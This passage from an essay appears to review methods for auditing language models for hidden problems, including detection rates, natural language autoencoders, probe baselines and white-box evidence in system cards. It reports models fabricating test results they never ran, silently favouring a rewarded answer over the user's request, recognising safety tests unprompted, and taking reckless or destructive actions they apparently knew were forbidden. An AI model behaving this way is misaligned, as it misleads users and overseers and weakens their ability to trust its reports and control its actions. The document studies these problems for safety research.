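A hypothetical calculation shows why both rates matter. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden problem and that the audit raises a false alarm on 5% of the models that don't. If *d* is the share of real problems that the audit detects, the chance that a model with a clean result still has a problem is

0.10 × (1 − *d*) / [0.10 × (1 − *d*) + 0.90 × 0.95]

If 100 of 1,000 models have a problem, an audit that detects 60% of problems misses 40 of them and correctly passes 855 of the 900 sound models. Of the 895 clean results, 40 are wrong, or about 4.5%. If the audit detects only 30% of problems, 70 of 925 clean results are wrong, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model has a problem only from 10% to about 7.6%.

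Alarms from the better audit are more informative, but still far from conclusive. That audit raises 60 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so an alarm means a 57% chance of a problem, compared with 40% for the weaker audit.

Detection rates of 30% and 60% are close to the range that Sheshadri and colleagues measured, although their generous scoring makes a direct comparison unreliable. The average detection rate across tools was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had behaviours planted through conversations and the stricter training against confession. At that rate, the risk remaining after a clean result would be 8.3%.

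Repeating the audit helps less than its detection rate suggests, because the same agent tends to miss the same things. With chat alone, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17. In an extreme case, a tool could detect 30% of problems because it always finds the same three kinds in ten and never finds the other seven, so a second clean run would add no information. A different tool might find what the first one missed. When the agent could read summaries from Petri, an automated program that tests models in long conversations, it found the deference in 41 of 64 runs but the concern for animal welfare in only 37.

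### How far planted behaviours resemble real ones

The detection rates come from problems that researchers deliberately created. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that creating problems through narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, which may make their models easier to audit than one whose faults developed gradually throughout training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours helps with those that arise naturally.

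Even when researchers plant the behaviour, an audit's success depends partly on how they trained the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that, in models with planted biases, black-box audits succeeded more often the more often a model put its bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79. Other measures of how well the planting had worked also predicted success, in much the same way with or without white-box tools.

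*Pando* (2026) raises another problem with comparing tools. If a model would reveal its behaviour to anyone who asked well, a white-box tool can appear to help merely because it prompts the auditor to ask better questions. The benchmark therefore controls whether a model explains itself truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and gives black-box and white-box methods the same budget. When the explanations were truthful, plain prompting matched or beat every white-box method. Truthful models need an internal check least, so this result is weak evidence about models that conceal their reasons.

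### Activations turned into sentences

For its own models, Anthropic has been using a white-box tool newer than any that Sheshadri and colleagues tested. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work as a pair. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector *h* and writes a short description *z* in English. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises the average of

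‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) therefore does the job of an SAE with a paragraph of text in place of a list of features. The descriptions preserved 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective does not reward a description for being true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary passages, and the style of those summaries persisted through the later training. The descriptions could still be false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source that the passage never mentions. False claims like this were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring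 words.

Auditors most want to know what a model believes or intends, but claims about this can't be checked against the passage the way claims about the passage's contents can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their error analysis covers only claims about the passage's contents.

The researchers therefore looked for other evidence in each case. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the model switched to it, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong evidence for the interpretability claim because the search could easily have found none.

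In another test, Opus 4.6 was told in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change of the same kind did. A similar edit, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" as the planned rhyme in a poem, worked only about half the time.

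The hardest claim to verify is that a model recognises a safety test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 words or word pieces from each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grader flagged any of the 50 descriptions. Even rare errors add up under this rule. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, it would wrongly flag

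1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of transcripts. On 50 transcripts of real programming work, it flagged two, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. That is reassuring, but with so few transcripts the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

As the researchers expected, the measure was higher on tests than in real use, and it fell when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. A verbalizer that only recognised test-like text would also produce both results. The verbalizer is as large as the model it describes, so it may be computing something itself, as Nanda suspected the nonlinear probe on Othello-GPT was doing.

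### Probes for truth and for the user's identity

Probes that would be attractive for an audit may also rely on information available from the text alone. A probe for truth could help catch a model stating something it represents as false, and a probe for the user's identity could show whether a model treats people differently. Garg compared published probes of both kinds with a floor, here the score of a simple classifier given only short sequences of characters or words from the input.

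| Probe | Text-only floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: trained on comparisons of numbers, tested on Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Truth: trained on statements about cities and their negations, tested on negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 |
| User's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The truth probes clearly pass. On translations, the probe is nearly perfect, while the text classifier does no better than chance because the wording that distinguishes true from false statements about numbers doesn't help there. Testing on a new subject is essential here, because when Garg trained and tested the text classifier on number comparisons alone, it scored 0.97 to 0.99, which left almost no room for a probe to do better.

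The user probes score just as highly, but every score is within the margin of error of the text classifier's. The conversations came from role-play in which the supposed user was meant to reveal the attribute, so a reader could identify it from the text alone. Garg concludes that these scores neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. Less revealing conversations would make a better test. The classifier's score already drops to between 0.76 and 0.90 when it learns from conversations written by a different chatbot.

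The published probes of Llama-2 provide evidence that it maps places worldwide and in the US, but not that it maps New York City at street level. Garg's baseline, which predicts coordinates only from the spelling of place names, reached an *R*² of 0.61 for places worldwide. The probes closed 63% to 77% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score for places worldwide and in the US. Within New York City, the baseline reached 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36.

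A text-only baseline would also help in evaluating NLAs, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say can reveal a user's gender or occupation. They concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on their quantitative tests.

### Findings in the system cards

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, uses evidence from the model's internals to check the behavioural tests. A capable model might pass those tests by hiding its intentions, and its written reasoning may not reveal them. Mythos 5.1 was better than most earlier Claude models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that it is harder to monitor.

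For the internal check, a Claude-based investigator read transcripts alongside NLA descriptions and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. Claude grouped the results into patterns, and people reviewed them.

One finding came from a programming session in which the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game. The model reported that its second version "wins decisively" in its own test runs, though it had no means of running code. The NLA descriptions of that passage included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". The transcript alone shows that the results were invented. The descriptions imply that the model also represented them as invented while writing them, which would make the statement closer to a lie than to a mistake. But the verbalizer might have independently inferred from the text that no test was run.

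In a second case, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. It declined to make the user's major decisions and recommended friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, yet the descriptions at several points referred to it as a scored exercise. If the descriptions are accurate, the model's good conduct is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real person. The transcript gives some support for this reading, because much later the model's visible reasoning briefly included the possibility that the scenario was a role-play or a test.

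The third finding concerns an earlier model, Mythos 5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". If so, it needs a different remedy from a model that doesn't recognise an action as forbidden, which needs better information.

Anthropic's confidence varies with the level of detail. In the examples from Mythos 5.1, it writes that the descriptions "suggested" or "indicate" something about the model, but its list of patterns is less hedged, stating for example that the model "internally knows it was fabricated". Overall, Anthropic judges that none of the patterns points to significant misalignment. In the card, it also raises its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", because of incidents in cybersecurity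 tests, not anything found in the activations.

Two features of the method limit the findings. The investigator mostly read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it could help explain known bad behaviour but was poorly suited to discovering behaviour that looked normal. Every activation also came from an early snapshot, taken before training had finished, so the weights Anthropic examined are not the ones it released. Studying a retrained copy of Othello-GPT creates the same difficulty for claims about a fixed model, although a snapshot from the same training run is presumably much more similar to the released model than a retrained copy is to the original.

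Anthropic released the successor on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and its system card again has a section on white-box evidence. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low. But he describes Anthropic's decisions about risk categories as "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes an overall judgement without saying in advance what result would have changed it.

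### Weeks of access and years of access

People who could download the weights corrected the claims about the three older models. Some corrections came quickly, as with Nanda's linear probes on Othello-GPT, but others took years. Gorton found the missing curve detectors four years after the original catalogue, and Zhang and colleagues showed four years after the IOI circuit's discovery that it misses most of the model's errors. By comparison, the successor to Mythos 5.1 was released only 69 days after the Mythos 5.1 card.

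Researchers outside Anthropic also can't repeat the analysis of Mythos 5.1, because its weights are not public. They can't train a second NLA from a different random start and compare its descriptions with those of the first, or look for another explanation that fits equally well, as Chen and colleagues did with circuits in GPT-2 small. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained NLAs for several open models. Outsiders can use these to measure how often the method is wrong in general, but not to determine whether a particular description of Mythos 5.1 was right.

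In other respects, a developer's own auditors are better placed than any outsider was with the older models. They have the training data, which researchers lack for GPT-2 small. In Opus 4.6, that data confirmed the explanation for the language switching. Auditors can also examine snapshots from training, correct a fault before release, and combine tools, following up a doubtful reading of the activations with a decisive test by another method.

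Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models along with the agent and the training data. These models are fixed, like GPT-2 small, but what is hidden in each one is already known. Later researchers can therefore run new tools on the same weights and compare the results with the 35.5% for chat alone.
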